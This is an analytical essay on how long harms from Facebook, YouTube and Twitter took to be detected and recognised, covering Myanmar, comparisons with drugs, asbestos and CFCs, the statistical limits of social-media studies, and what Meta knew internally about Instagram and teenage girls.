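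Facebook's software could not reliably detect harmful posts in Burmese, partly because of fonts. Computers store each letter as a number, and most of the world uses a standard called Unicode to assign those numbers. Most people in Myanmar instead used a font called Zawgyi, which assigns some of the same numbers to different Burmese characters. The same insult could therefore reach Facebook's software as two different strings of numbers, and software that recognized one could miss the other. Warofka wrote that the lack of a single standard also made it harder for users to report harmful posts.

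BSR found that most people in Myanmar shared a post by copying and pasting its text instead of pressing the share button, which made removal less effective. Deleting the original would leave the copies online, with no link between them for a moderator to follow.

Facebook's own figures show improvement in detecting hate speech after it hired reviewers and worked on detection. Of the hate speech it acted on, Facebook found 13% before anyone reported it in the last quarter of 2017, and 63% of about 64,000 items in the third quarter of 2018. But these percentages exclude posts that Facebook never acted on, so the figure could reach 63% or higher even if the company missed most hateful posts.

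Facebook had no staff or office in Myanmar. An office would have carried risks, since the authorities prosecuted at least 61 people for online speech between June 2016 and May 2017 and might have pressed local employees for user data. These risks don't explain the shortage of moderators, who could work from Dublin or elsewhere. With no office to contact, local groups had to email employees they happened to know. The response to a warning depended on whether that employee was awake, still in the job and able to get others to act.

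Money probably influenced Facebook's response indirectly. In 2018 Facebook earned about $11 per user in the Asia-Pacific region, against more than $100 in the United States and Canada. At the regional average, Myanmar's 20 million accounts would have brought in $220 million, about 0.4% of the company's revenue, and the true figure must have been far lower because the region includes Japan and Australia. A hundred reviewers would have cost only a few million dollars, so Facebook probably didn't refuse to hire them because of the expense. More likely, senior managers gave little attention to such a small market. This is an inference, because no published document shows Facebook weighing revenue against safety in Myanmar.

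Outsiders brought the evidence of harm in Myanmar to Facebook, so a lack of information was not the main obstacle. This differed from the case of teenagers, where the company had its own research and knew more than outsiders did.

### Facebook's part in the violence

There is no longer serious dispute that the army ran a hate campaign on Facebook and hid its involvement in some of the pages, that people warned the company for years, and that Facebook accepted it had done too little. These facts do not establish how many people would have escaped violence if Facebook had acted in 2014.

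The strongest official finding came on 19 November 2026, when the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017. The judges treated the military's hate speech, including its Facebook posts, as part of the circumstantial evidence that the army intended genocide. The posts would be evidence of that intent even if nobody had read them, but the judges came closer to a finding about effects when they wrote that the hate campaign and discriminatory laws together had "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence".

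The court voted fourteen to one to reject a separate claim that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide. It was not satisfied that the people who wrote them had the specific intent to destroy the Rohingya or had directly called for genocide. This finding is weak evidence of whether the posts did harm. The court can judge only states, so it did not rule on Facebook.

Amnesty International goes further and holds that Meta's algorithms "substantially contributed" to the atrocities. If this is right, Facebook not only hosted hateful posts but also recommended them to people who would not otherwise have seen them. A ranked feed could well do that, since anger makes people comment and share. But, as with YouTube's recommendations before 2019, outsiders don't have the records to check whether it did. BSR, which interviewed Facebook employees, wrote that the relationship between posts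 and offline harm was "not fully understood".

Myanmar's earlier violence is a reason for caution in attributing the 2017 campaign to Facebook. The army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country in 1978 and again in 1991 and 1992, before Facebook existed. In 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online, violence in Rakhine displaced more than 100,000 people. Soldiers acting under orders in 2017 did not need Facebook posts to direct them. Facebook could more plausibly have encouraged civilians to join in, or made the rest of the country more willing to accept the campaign.

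The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott measured an effect of that kind in Rwanda, the case Madden had raised. Hills blocked the signal of a radio station that urged people to kill Tutsis, so some villages could hear it and similar villages nearby could not. He estimated in 2014 that the broadcasts accounted for about 10% of participation in the genocide. Phone companies in Myanmar built their networks town by town from 2014, so researchers could in principle make a similar comparison there, at least for riots and attacks by civilians, but nobody appears to have published one.

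Facebook kept data from the accounts and pages it removed in 2018, and by August 2020 it had begun giving data to the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar. The mechanism gave the parties in the genocide case a report on anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook, according to IIMM's *ICJ*. Such data can show what the army posted, but researchers would also need to know who saw the posts, and when, to measure the posts' effect.

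## The delays compared with each other and with medicines

United Nations investigators recognized the harm in Myanmar two years after Facebook became common there. For YouTube and extremism, the same step took 16 years. The table puts all ten digital harms on one scale, with a dash where a step has not happened or does not apply.

| Harm | Mass adoption | First public warning | First measurement | Official recognition | Corrective action | Evidence delay | Recognition delay |
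|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest ads beside Black names (AdSense) | 2005 | 2013 | 2013 | – | – | 8 | – |
| Racial exclusion options (Facebook) | 2008 | 2016 | none needed | 2018 | 2016, incomplete until 2019 | – | 10 |
| Skewed delivery of job and housing ads (Facebook) | 2008 | 2018 | 2019 | 2019 | 2023 | 11 | 11 |
| Skewed delivery of education ads (Facebook) | 2008 | 2024 | 2024 | – | – | 16 | – |
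| Friends' data open to apps (Facebook) | 2008 | 2008 | 2008 | 2009 | 2015 | 0 | 1 |
| Extremist recommendations (YouTube) | 2006 | 2013 | 2019 | 2022 | 2019 | 13 | 16 |
| Political opinion (Facebook) | 2008 | 2011 | 2023 | 2022 | – | 15 | 14 |
| Political opinion (Twitter) | 2011 | 2011 | 2026 | 2022 | – | 15 | 11 |
| Adolescent mental health (Facebook) | 2008 | 2011 | 2013 | 2023 | 2024 | 5 | 15 |
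| Violence in Myanmar (Facebook) | 2016 | 2014 | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 | 2 | 2 |

Some entries are weaker than they look. For the arrest ads and the education ads, the study that measured the harm also counts as the warning, because no earlier warning is on record. The European Union recognized the YouTube and political-opinion harms only as risks, and the first measurement of Facebook's effect on political opinion found no effect. The mental-health delay would be 14 years instead of 5 if the evidence were dated from the college study by Braghieri and colleagues rather than from the two small studies of 2013.

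The evidence delays run from 0 to 16 years and the recognition delays from 1 to 16. The shortest were for harms that people could see directly, such as the permissions an app asked for or the threats that people in Myanmar read on their phones. Most of the long ones were for harms that appear only when somebody compares two groups. The exclusion options had a long delay even though any advertiser could see them in a menu, but Facebook did not add them until about 2014.

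The median is 11 years in both columns, but it deserves little weight because another ten harms could easily give a different one. Leaving out the friends' data and Myanmar would raise the median evidence delay to 13 years. Seven of the ten harms concern Facebook, and six of those start from the same year. All ten are also harms that journalists, academics and courts wrote about enough to date.

### Counting from launch

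| Harm | Launch | Evidence delay from launch | Recognition delay from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest ads | 2003 | 10 | – |
| Racial exclusion options | 2004 | – | 14 |
| Skewed job and housing ads | 2004 | 15 | 15 |
| Skewed education ads | 2004 | 20 | – |
| Friends' data open to apps | 2004 | 4 | 5 |
| Extremist recommendations | 2005 | 14 | 17 |
| Political opinion, Facebook | 2004 | 19 | 18 |
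| Political opinion, Twitter | 2006 | 20 | 16 |
| Adolescent mental health | 2004 | 9 | 19 |
| Violence in Myanmar | 2004 | 14 | 14 |

Counting from launch lengthens the delays by between one year, for YouTube, and twelve, for Myanmar. The median evidence delay rises from 11 years to 14, and the median recognition delay from 11 to between 15 and 16. The Myanmar figure is misleading because almost nobody in the country was online for Facebook's first decade. The 14-year figure for the exclusion options is nearly as misleading, because at most 4 of those years came after Facebook released the categories.

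The time from first warning to official recognition does not depend on the start date. It ranges from one year for the friends' data and the skewed job and housing ads to 12 years for adolescent mental health.

### Withdrawn drugs

Medicines are a useful comparison because regulators watch them for harm after they go on sale, a practice called postmarket surveillance. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected reactions, and the regulator can add a warning to the label or take the drug off the market. Companies must also test a drug on people before selling it, a requirement Facebook did not face. However, these trials miss a good deal of harm. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, points out that they are often short and involve relatively few patients, who tend to be similar to one another.

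The largest study of drug withdrawals is Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. The researchers searched regulators' websites, World Health Organization lists, medical databases and textbooks for prescription drugs that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn since 1950 because of a suspected reaction. For each drug they recorded the years of its launch, the first report of the reaction and the first withdrawal in any country.

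| Median time | All 462 drugs | 286 drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The first two rows do not add up to the third because each median is the middle of its own list, and a different drug may be in the middle each time. Withdrawal times also varied widely, with the middle half of the 462 drugs withdrawn between 6 and 34 years after launch. Onakpoya and colleagues found no relation between how quickly the first report came and how quickly withdrawal followed.

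A first reported reaction to a drug is roughly equivalent to a first public warning about a digital technology, and a drug's withdrawal to a corrective action. Half of the ten digital warnings came within eight years of launch. That matches the median time to a first reported reaction for all the withdrawn drugs, but is twice the median for those launched after 1960. Companies have at least partly corrected six of the ten digital harms, 11 to 20 years after launch, and even the fastest correction took longer than the median withdrawal of a drug launched after 1960.

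That comparison makes the digital products look better than they should, because a withdrawal removes the drug from use, while Facebook and YouTube stayed in use after every correction. But many withdrawals reached only some patients. Regulators or manufacturers withdrew 179 of the 462 drugs in just one country, and only 43 worldwide.

Regulators also often acted on weak evidence. In 71% of withdrawals, the best evidence was case reports or something similar, such as doctors' accounts of individual patients who fell ill. That share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the last group contains only 26 drugs.

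### Drugs that stayed on sale

Few drugs are dangerous enough to withdraw, so counting warnings as well as withdrawals gives a fuller picture of how surveillance works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 222 new drugs from 2001 to 2010. According to Medical Xpress (2017), 32% of them had at least one safety event between approval and February 2017. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and 59 public safety notices. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

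The delay was even shorter for a group of cancer drugs. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, followed 52 drugs to which the FDA gave early approval between 2011 and 2020, based on indirect signs that they worked. The median time to the first safety action was 2.2 years. Most actions added a warning or precaution to the label, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons.

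The median of 2.2 years covers only the 36 drugs that had a safety action by April 2025. The other 16 had none after at least four years on sale. If all 52 are ordered by delay, with those 16 at the end, the middle falls near the 27th drug. Three-quarters of the 36, or 27 drugs, had a safety action within 3.8 years, so the median for the whole group is close to 3.8 years.

Mooghali and colleagues also found that safety actions were more common for drugs whose FDA-required studies after approval included a safety analysis. Of the 13 such drugs, 12 had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Closer study may have uncovered more harm, or the FDA may have required it for drugs it already suspected of causing harm.

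### Asbestos and CFCs

Other industries have produced much longer delays. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected fourteen histories of hazards that governments and others once considered harmless.

*Asbestos*, a chapter by Gee and Greenberg, begins with the opening of a mine in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned that asbestos dust was injuring workers and reported that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. The first health study, in 1930, covered 363 workers. It found the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of those employed for 20 years or more and in none of those employed for less than four. Britain regulated the dust in factories in 1931 and decided in 1998 to ban asbestos. The warning came 19 years after the mine opened, the health study 51 years after, the first rules 52 and the decision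 to ban 119.

Asbestos also caused lung cancer, which took longer to recognize. The epidemiologist Richard Doll published the first strong measurement in 1955, finding ten times the expected risk among workers with at least 20 years' exposure. The 1931 rules had been in force for 24 years by then, so an authority can recognize one harm from a product decades before it recognizes another.

The industry producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, dates from the 1930s. About forty years passed before the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments then responded quickly. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1977 according to the European Environment Agency, or 1978 according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. In 1985, Joe Farman and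 colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported their measurements of the ozone layer. Two years later, 24 nations and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, according to *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013).

The United States acted on CFCs seven or eight years before the Antarctic measurements, based on a chemical prediction. YouTube's 2019 change is the closest digital parallel, though it followed press reports rather than a prediction.

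### What the lists leave out

All of these records share a bias, because they include a hazard only after someone has established that it was harmful. The European Environment Agency's editors acknowledged this and looked for opposite cases, in which authorities had taken precautions against something harmless. They invited industry representatives to suggest some and considered an American collection of about 25 alleged false alarms. They judged none suitable, so all fourteen histories are of late discoveries.

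Such a collection makes early warnings look more reliable than they were. If people issue 100 warnings about new products and 10 turn out to be right, the authorities face all 100 at once without knowing which 10 to believe. A history of only those 10 will describe far-sighted people whom the authorities ignored, and readers may conclude that the authorities should have listened.

Gee and Greenberg describe a similar mistake in the asbestos industry, but with the opposite bias. Workers pointed to retired colleagues who came to the factory's annual pensioners' party apparently unharmed after 20 or 30 years in the dust. This evidence left out the workers whom asbestos had killed.

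Regulators keep a list of every drug they approve, so researchers can estimate what share later have safety problems. In one group of 222 drugs, 32% had a safety event. Lexchin found that 22 of the 528 new drugs Canada approved from 1990 to 2009, or 4.2%, later left the market. No regulator keeps a list of every widely used digital product and every harm people have blamed on it, so nobody can say what share of such products do harm. Ten cases chosen because they were well documented cannot be used to estimate that share.

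### Right truncation

The same lists also make recent delays look too short. A record is right-truncated if it includes only cases whose final event happened by a certain date. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, illustrate this with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Those who fell ill on 31 March must have died within five days. A researcher who averaged the times would conclude that people were dying faster as the epidemic went on, even if the disease had not changed.

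Harms from products behave in the same way. Suppose every product has one harm, which takes anywhere from 1 to 20 years after launch to come to light, with each number of years equally likely. The true average delay is 10.5 years. For products launched 4 years ago, only delays of 1, 2, 3 or 4 years can have ended, and their average is 2.5. The other 80% of the harms are real, but nobody has found them yet. In general, for products up to 20 years old,

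average delay on record = (years since launch + 1) ÷ 2

In this example, products launched 10 years ago have an average recorded delay of 5.5 years, and those launched 20 years ago have the full 10.5. Sorting the record by launch date would make detection appear to get steadily faster, although its speed has not changed.

Mixing old and new products reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. With one launch in each of the past 20 years, the average recorded delay would be about 7.3 years, still three years too short. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* explains that this bias is worst in a growing epidemic, when recent cases are multiplying. A period in which companies launch more and more products would have the same effect.

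### Whether newer drugs' harms come to light faster

Onakpoya and colleagues attribute the shorter delays for newer drugs largely to better monitoring and reporting, and suggest that stricter regulation or larger numbers of patients may also have helped. Their record of withdrawals ends in 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 could not appear with a delay of more than eight years, and they did not correct for this. The cutoff most affects their shortest figure, a median of 3 years to withdrawal for 72 drugs from 1990 to 2009.

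The early end of the record is also distorted, because all but one of the withdrawals date from the 1950s or later. A drug launched in 1900 therefore appears with a delay of at least 50 years, and any drug of that age that sellers abandoned within a decade is missing. The record overstates the delays for old drugs and understates them for new ones, and both errors exaggerate the improvement.

Lexchin's Canadian study allows a rough check, because it gives the dates for all 22 withdrawn drugs. The last of the 528 approvals came at the end of 2009 and the study ended on 1 October 2013, so regulators or the manufacturer had at least three years and nine months to withdraw each drug. Counting only withdrawals within that time after approval compares old and new drugs over the same period.

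| Approved | Drugs approved | Withdrawn by October 2013 | Median time to withdrawal | Longest time | Withdrawn within 3 years 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 129 | 5 | 9.6 years | 21.2 years | 1 |
| 1995–1999 | 166 | 7 | 2.9 years | 4.9 years | 6 |
| 2000–2004 | 119 | 5 | 5.5 years | 9.8 years | 1 |
| 2005–2009 | 114 | 5 | 3.3 years | 4.6 years | 4 |

The median fell from 9.6 years in the first group to 3.3 in the last, but this is not evidence of improvement. Four of the five drugs in the first group took almost nine years or longer to leave the market. No drug approved from 2005 onwards had been on sale for more than eight years and nine months, so delays that long could not yet have appeared among them. The equal-time column goes 1, 6, 1, 4, which shows no trend, though there are too few drugs to rule out a real improvement.

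Some of the improvement is probably real. Canada received 4,663 reports of suspected reactions in 1998 and 41,923 in 2011, a ninefold rise, while prescriptions only doubled. More reports should mean that someone notices a reaction sooner, but the published medians can't show how much sooner.

Studies of boxed warnings in the United States suggest that longer follow-up can lengthen the measured delay. According to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, an early study of drugs approved up to 1999 found that half of new boxed warnings came within 7 years of a drug's introduction. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) covered 748 drugs approved from 1975 to 2009. The Hospitalist reports that half of the warnings in that study came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years, and that some withdrawals came as late as 30 years. The two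 studies may differ in other ways, but the extra years of observation are a likely reason for the later figure. To allow for this, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* covers only therapies from 1990 to 2010, so that each had been in use for at least 15 years.

### The limit on the digital delays

By 2026, 18 years had passed since Facebook's mass adoption and 15 since Twitter's, so no delay could be longer than that for either. Several of the recorded delays are close to these limits. The first measurement of how Twitter's ranking affects political opinion took 15 years, the longest possible, and the study of education ads on Facebook took 16 of a possible 18. Longer delays have probably begun but not yet ended. Their number is unknown because, as Seaman and colleagues explain, truncated data cannot be used to estimate what share of delays exceed the longest observable one.

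The dashes in the first table are easier to handle, since those harms are at least on the list. No authority has officially recognized the arrest ads in 21 years or the education ads in 18. The average recognition delay is 10 years without these two cases. Including them at their present length raises it to 11.9 years, and it will keep rising until a regulator or court acts. For a chatbot that reached 100 million users in 2023, any harm already recognized has a delay of at most three years, even if other harms take much longer to come to light.

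## Why small harms spread over many people are hard to detect

Most of the long delays involved diffuse harms, which leave many people slightly worse off on average, with no single event to point to. Facebook's effect on students' moods is one example. Discrete harms are identifiable events, such as a death or a denied housing offer, and a few cases can be enough to establish them. Detecting a diffuse harm often requires comparing larger groups than outside researchers can assemble.

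### How many people a study needs

If researchers compare the average mood of n people who use a product with that of n people who do not, the two averages will differ a little by chance even if the product has no effect. Measured in standard deviations of mood, these chance differences are typically about √(2/n), or 0.14 with 100 people per group.

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which means it must exceed 1.96 × √(2/n). They also want an 80% chance of passing that threshold when the effect is real, so the true difference must be larger by a further 0.84 × √(2/n). Setting the true difference, d, equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

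people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

| Effect, in standard deviations | Where it comes from | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | what researchers conventionally call a small effect | 390 |
| 0.085 | Facebook's arrival at American colleges | 2,170 |
| 0.060 | giving up Facebook in 2020 | 4,360 |
| 0.041 | giving up Instagram in 2020 | 9,340 |

Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size (d), detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Surveying the same people before and after the study reduces the number needed, by about half if each person's two answers are closely related.

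Few studies have been large enough to detect small harms. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments run in 2020, identifies seven earlier ones in which people gave up social media for at least a week. Their samples ranged from 130 to 1,955 people, and their margins of error spanned 0.28 standard deviations on average. If such a study estimated an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations, the true value could plausibly lie between −0.08 and 0.20, so nobody could tell whether quitting had helped.

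Small studies can also exaggerate effects. With 70 people per group, a difference must reach 0.33 to be statistically significant, which is nearly four times the college estimate. One of the seven studies, with 140 people, reported an effect of 0.47.

Allcott and colleagues reached a larger sample because Meta put invitations at the top of users' feeds, but only 17,802 of the 10.6 million people invited on Facebook completed the final survey, fewer than two in a thousand. Researchers without a company's help usually recruit far fewer people. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 people for six weeks, some of whom had a browser extension that hid toxic posts. Split into two equal groups, a sample of that size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, unless earlier survey answers improved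 the precision.

### Rare outcomes

Suicides and hospital admissions are much harder to study than mood, because most people in any sample will never experience one. Suppose an outcome affects 10 people in 100,000 each year, and a product raises that to 12. The unit here is the person-year, meaning one person followed for one year. With r₁ and r₂ as the two yearly rates,

person-years per group = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₂ − r₁)²

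which comes to 7.85 × 0.00022 ÷ 0.00002², or about 4.3 million. Groups that large would have about 430 cases without the product and 520 with it. Six weeks with 664 people amounts to 77 person-years, so researchers would have to run about 130 such studies to expect a single case.

If a service with a billion users gives a new feature to half of them, each group accumulates 4.3 million person-years in a little over three days. A service with 100 million users needs about a month. This speed helps only if the harm acts at once, since three days of observation cannot reveal an illness that takes a year to develop, however many people are observed.

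The company also has to know who fell ill. It has records of who used the product, but hospitals and death registries hold the records of illnesses and deaths. Linking the two requires names in both sets of records and permission to match them. An outsider usually has neither the usage records nor the permission. National suicide figures are public, but they do not separate people who used an app from those who did not.

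Companies can detect small effects spread over many people when those effects are on sales. Facebook offers advertisers "lift studies", in which it shows an ad to one random group, withholds it from another and compares how many people in each go on to buy. *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (2018) calculates how many people such a study needs. *Close Enough?* (2022) covers 1,673 randomized advertising experiments, and in most of them the ads led to less than one extra purchase or similar action per hundred people. Facebook can count purchases because online shops can report them to it, but doctors don't report diagnoses to it.

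Without such records, companies have to survey people, and they lose most of the advantage of having many users. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022) examines campaigns that reached billions of users. The platform limited the number of survey answers per study to avoid annoying people, and the average study had 1,861. From a starting level of 55%, a study of that size could reliably detect only changes of about six percentage points or more.

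### When almost everyone has the product

The sample sizes so far assume two equal groups. If researchers instead survey people at random, the groups depend on p, the share of people who already have the product:

total sample = 7.85 ÷ (p × (1 − p) × d²)

| Share with the product | Total sample for an effect of 0.085 | People in it without the product |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,350 | 2,170 |
| 80% | 6,790 | 1,360 |
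| 95% | 22,900 | 1,140 |
| 99% | 110,000 | 1,100 |

Going from 50% to 95% adoption multiplies the sample needed by about five. The last column falls much more slowly, so a researcher with a good way to find people who lack the product could avoid most of the extra interviews.

The harder problem is that the remaining non-users are unusual. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) consider it essentially impossible to find non-users who represent the general population. Some may avoid social media because they are ill or isolated, others because they are content without it. If non-users were 0.1 standard deviations happier than users for reasons unrelated to social media, that difference would be larger than the college estimate. A larger sample would make the measurement more precise but would not remove this bias.

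According to *Modelling morbidity for neglected tropical diseases*, linking tobacco to lung cancer in the 1950s was difficult partly because so many people in Britain and the United States smoked. Researchers could still establish the link because smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over. A study of a product that raises a risk by 20% can tolerate much less error.

How a company releases a product therefore affects what anyone can later learn about it. If Facebook had opened to every college on the same day, depression would have risen at all of them together, and the college study could not have separated Facebook's effect from that of anything else that changed that term. A product that spreads as fast as ChatGPT did could go from rare to common between two rounds of a twice-yearly survey like the one the study used.

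Governments can partly recreate a comparison group by restricting a product. Mathai reports in *Indonesia blocks 4.8 million underage social media accounts* that Indonesia's rules for children under 16 led platforms to remove or deactivate more than 4.8 million accounts in three months. Researchers could compare Indonesian teenagers with those in countries without such rules, or with Indonesians just over the age limit. But many of the children who lost accounts had already used social media for years, and they still have older friends and siblings who use it.

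### Slow effects and changing products

Most experiments on social media last a few weeks, while the main worry is about years of use. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, gives the example of a 16-year-old who has used social media for two years. The important comparison is with the same two years without any use, but the usual experiment only compares continuing for another three weeks with stopping for three weeks.

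An experiment in which people stop using a product for a few weeks can miss a harm that builds slowly. Suppose an effect grows evenly to 0.085 over two years and fades at the same rate when a person stops. Three weeks without the product would then remove 3/104 of it, or about 0.0025, and detecting that would take 2.6 million people per group. At least some of the real effect fades faster, because Allcott and colleagues found an improvement of 0.06 after only five extra weeks without Facebook. But their experiment could not have detected an additional effect as slow as the one in this example.

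Short studies can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of smokers who quit for two weeks and become irritable and gain weight. A researcher who stopped there might conclude that smoking is good for people. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a CSMaP trial planned for 23 countries with over 8,000 people. Split into two equal groups, that sample is large enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations, but each participant cuts back on social media for only two weeks.

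Products also change faster than researchers can study them. Allcott and colleagues ran their experiments in autumn 2020 and published these results in April 2025. About 6% of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020 was political, and Meta has since reduced political content in both apps' feeds. The Facebook of the college study differed even more from today's, and had less than a hundredth as many users. Each result may be accurate, but for a version of the product that no longer exists.

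A harm is harder to detect when a study averages over people using different versions of a product. If a feature lowers mood by 0.10 standard deviations and half the people in the study have it, the average effect is 0.05, and the number of people needed per group rises from 1,570 to 6,280. The same happens when a harm is concentrated in one part of the population. Instagram's average effect was 0.041, but for women aged 18 to 24 it was 0.111, large enough to detect with 1,270 people per group. Allcott and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirmation.

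Participants who gave up Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, so it could have missed any harm they all share.

### Harm to a whole community

A person can be affected by a product that only other people use. An experiment that asks one person at a time to quit will miss this part of the harm, however many people take part. Felton distinguishes two quantities, which can be written for mood as

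individual effect = a person's mood if only that person quits − their mood if nobody quits

community effect = a person's mood if everybody quits − their mood if nobody quits

Felton imagines a student named Alice who quits social media while her friends keep using it. They still show her posts, so she keeps comparing herself with other people. Their low moods may affect hers, and they may spend less time with her in person. News outlets may also publish gloomier stories because those spread well online, and Alice will read them even without an account. The individual effect, meaning the effect of Alice's own use, leaves out most of this. If her own use harms her by 0.06 standard deviations and her friends' use harms her by another 0.06, an experiment in which people like her quit on their own will detect only the first 0.06.

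An experiment on voting shows that effects through friends can be large. In the United States, Facebook let some users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, this produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 more through the users' friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total. However, voting is unusually visible, and moods may not spread as strongly.

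To measure the community effect, researchers have to assign whole groups, such as schools or households, to quit or keep using the technology. This takes many more people because members of a group resemble each other, so each additional member adds less information. If 2% of the variation in mood lies between schools and each school has 500 students, the study needs about 11 times as many students. Detecting an effect of 0.085 would then require 48 schools (24,000 students) on each side instead of 2,170 students.

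Princeton University and SMRC, an Indonesian polling firm, ran a small version of such a trial with 1,502 adults in 30 cities. SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026) reports that the researchers asked 399 people to block social media for a month, asked 701 to do so with their households, and let 402 carry on as usual. On a well-being scale from 0 to 100, people who quit alone gained 0.8 points relative to those who carried on, and people whose households also took part gained 1.6. Only the second result was statistically significant.

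The household effect was twice as large, as expected from Felton's argument, but the evidence is weak. A trial with groups of about 400 can reliably detect only effects of 0.2 or more, and the household group was larger, so it was more likely to produce a significant result. The slides do not include a direct test of the difference between the two groups. But according to Felton, only about a third of the other household members complied, so the trial may have understated what a whole household could gain.

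The college study suggests that other people's use plays a smaller role. Its estimated effect of whole campuses joining Facebook was only about 40% larger than the effect of individuals leaving in 2020. If other people's use caused most of the harm, the difference should have been much larger.

### Why experiments and surveys disagree

Surveys often link social media to worse mental health or greater political hostility, while large experiments tend to find small effects or none. Researchers commonly trust the experiments more, because random assignment removes confounding, in which a third factor, such as loneliness, causes both heavy use and low mood.

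Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject this as a general rule. One of them is Amy Orben, whose 2019 analysis with Andrew Przybylski is a standard citation for the view that effects on adolescents are tiny. Bak-Coleman's group argues that experimenters also rely on assumptions, and that social media often breaks them. Experimenters have to assume that one participant's feed does not depend on what other people see, that stopping use has the opposite effect of starting it, and that the change in society is the sum of the changes in individuals. The group expects estimates to usually be too small when these assumptions fail. For instance, a person whom Facebook moves to a newest-first feed still sees posts that friends found through the ranked feed and shared.

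This is a good reason not to treat a null result as proof of safety, but it does not show that the surveys are right. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual survey methods to their own participants and compared the results with those of the experiment. The survey methods were wrong in unpredictable directions, sometimes showing harm as benefit or the reverse. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could reply that the experiment is a poor guide to effects on society, but both methods were estimating the effect of an individual's own use, where the experiment is most reliable.

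Effects through friends also cannot explain why surveys find larger harms than experiments. Felton points out that a survey comparing students who use social media more or less would, at best, estimate an individual effect, as experiments do. If social media makes a whole school worse off, its light users are worse off too, and comparing them with heavy users will not reveal the harm they share. Lasting effects could explain the gap, because surveys include people who have used social media for years, but so could confounding.

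The argument makes predictions that researchers can check. If stopping undoes only part of an effect, starting should have a larger effect than stopping, and the X experiment found this for political opinions. If harms build up over time, longer breaks should help more, but the seven earlier experiments, with breaks of at most four weeks, found an average improvement of 0.11, nearly twice what Allcott and colleagues found for a longer break from Facebook. Small studies tend to exaggerate effects, though, so this comparison is not decisive.

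Experiments can also overstate effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite "community notes", fact-checks that users write and attach to misleading posts. The notes worked well in trials, but a model of the 2020 US election predicted that they would hardly change what people saw, because influential accounts spread most false claims before a note appeared. Later observations matched this prediction. Experiments on people who are already looking at a note don't measure the effect of this delay.

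They propose combining methods that fail for different reasons and giving more weight to findings that several of them support. Felton reaches a similar conclusion. Comparing communities that receive a product at different times, as the college study did, answers more of these objections than any other single design, because it captures effects that spread through friends and measures what happens when people start using a product rather than when they stop. But this comparison is possible only if a company releases its product in stages.

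## What companies knew before the public did

A company can measure small harms that outside researchers cannot, because it has the usage records and can withhold a feature from some of its users. Meta studied several harms of its own products in private, so the public learned of its findings late. That lateness can be measured as

disclosure gap = year the public learned of a finding − year the company had it

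### Instagram and teenage girls

Instagram's researchers surveyed and interviewed teenagers in 2019 and 2020 about how the app affected them. They reported on a 2019 slide that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The public learned of this finding on 14 September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported on documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, had copied before leaving the company.

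Facebook released two of the slide decks later that month. According to Techyes' *This is Facebook’s internal research on the mental health effects of Instagram*, the company said it was "simply not accurate" that the research showed Instagram to be toxic for teenage girls. Its main correction was that the "one in three" figure meant a third of the girls who already said they had body image problems, not a third of all girls. If half of all girls had such problems, the figure would amount to one in six of all girls. Facebook added that for every problem in the survey except body image, 11 of the 12, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

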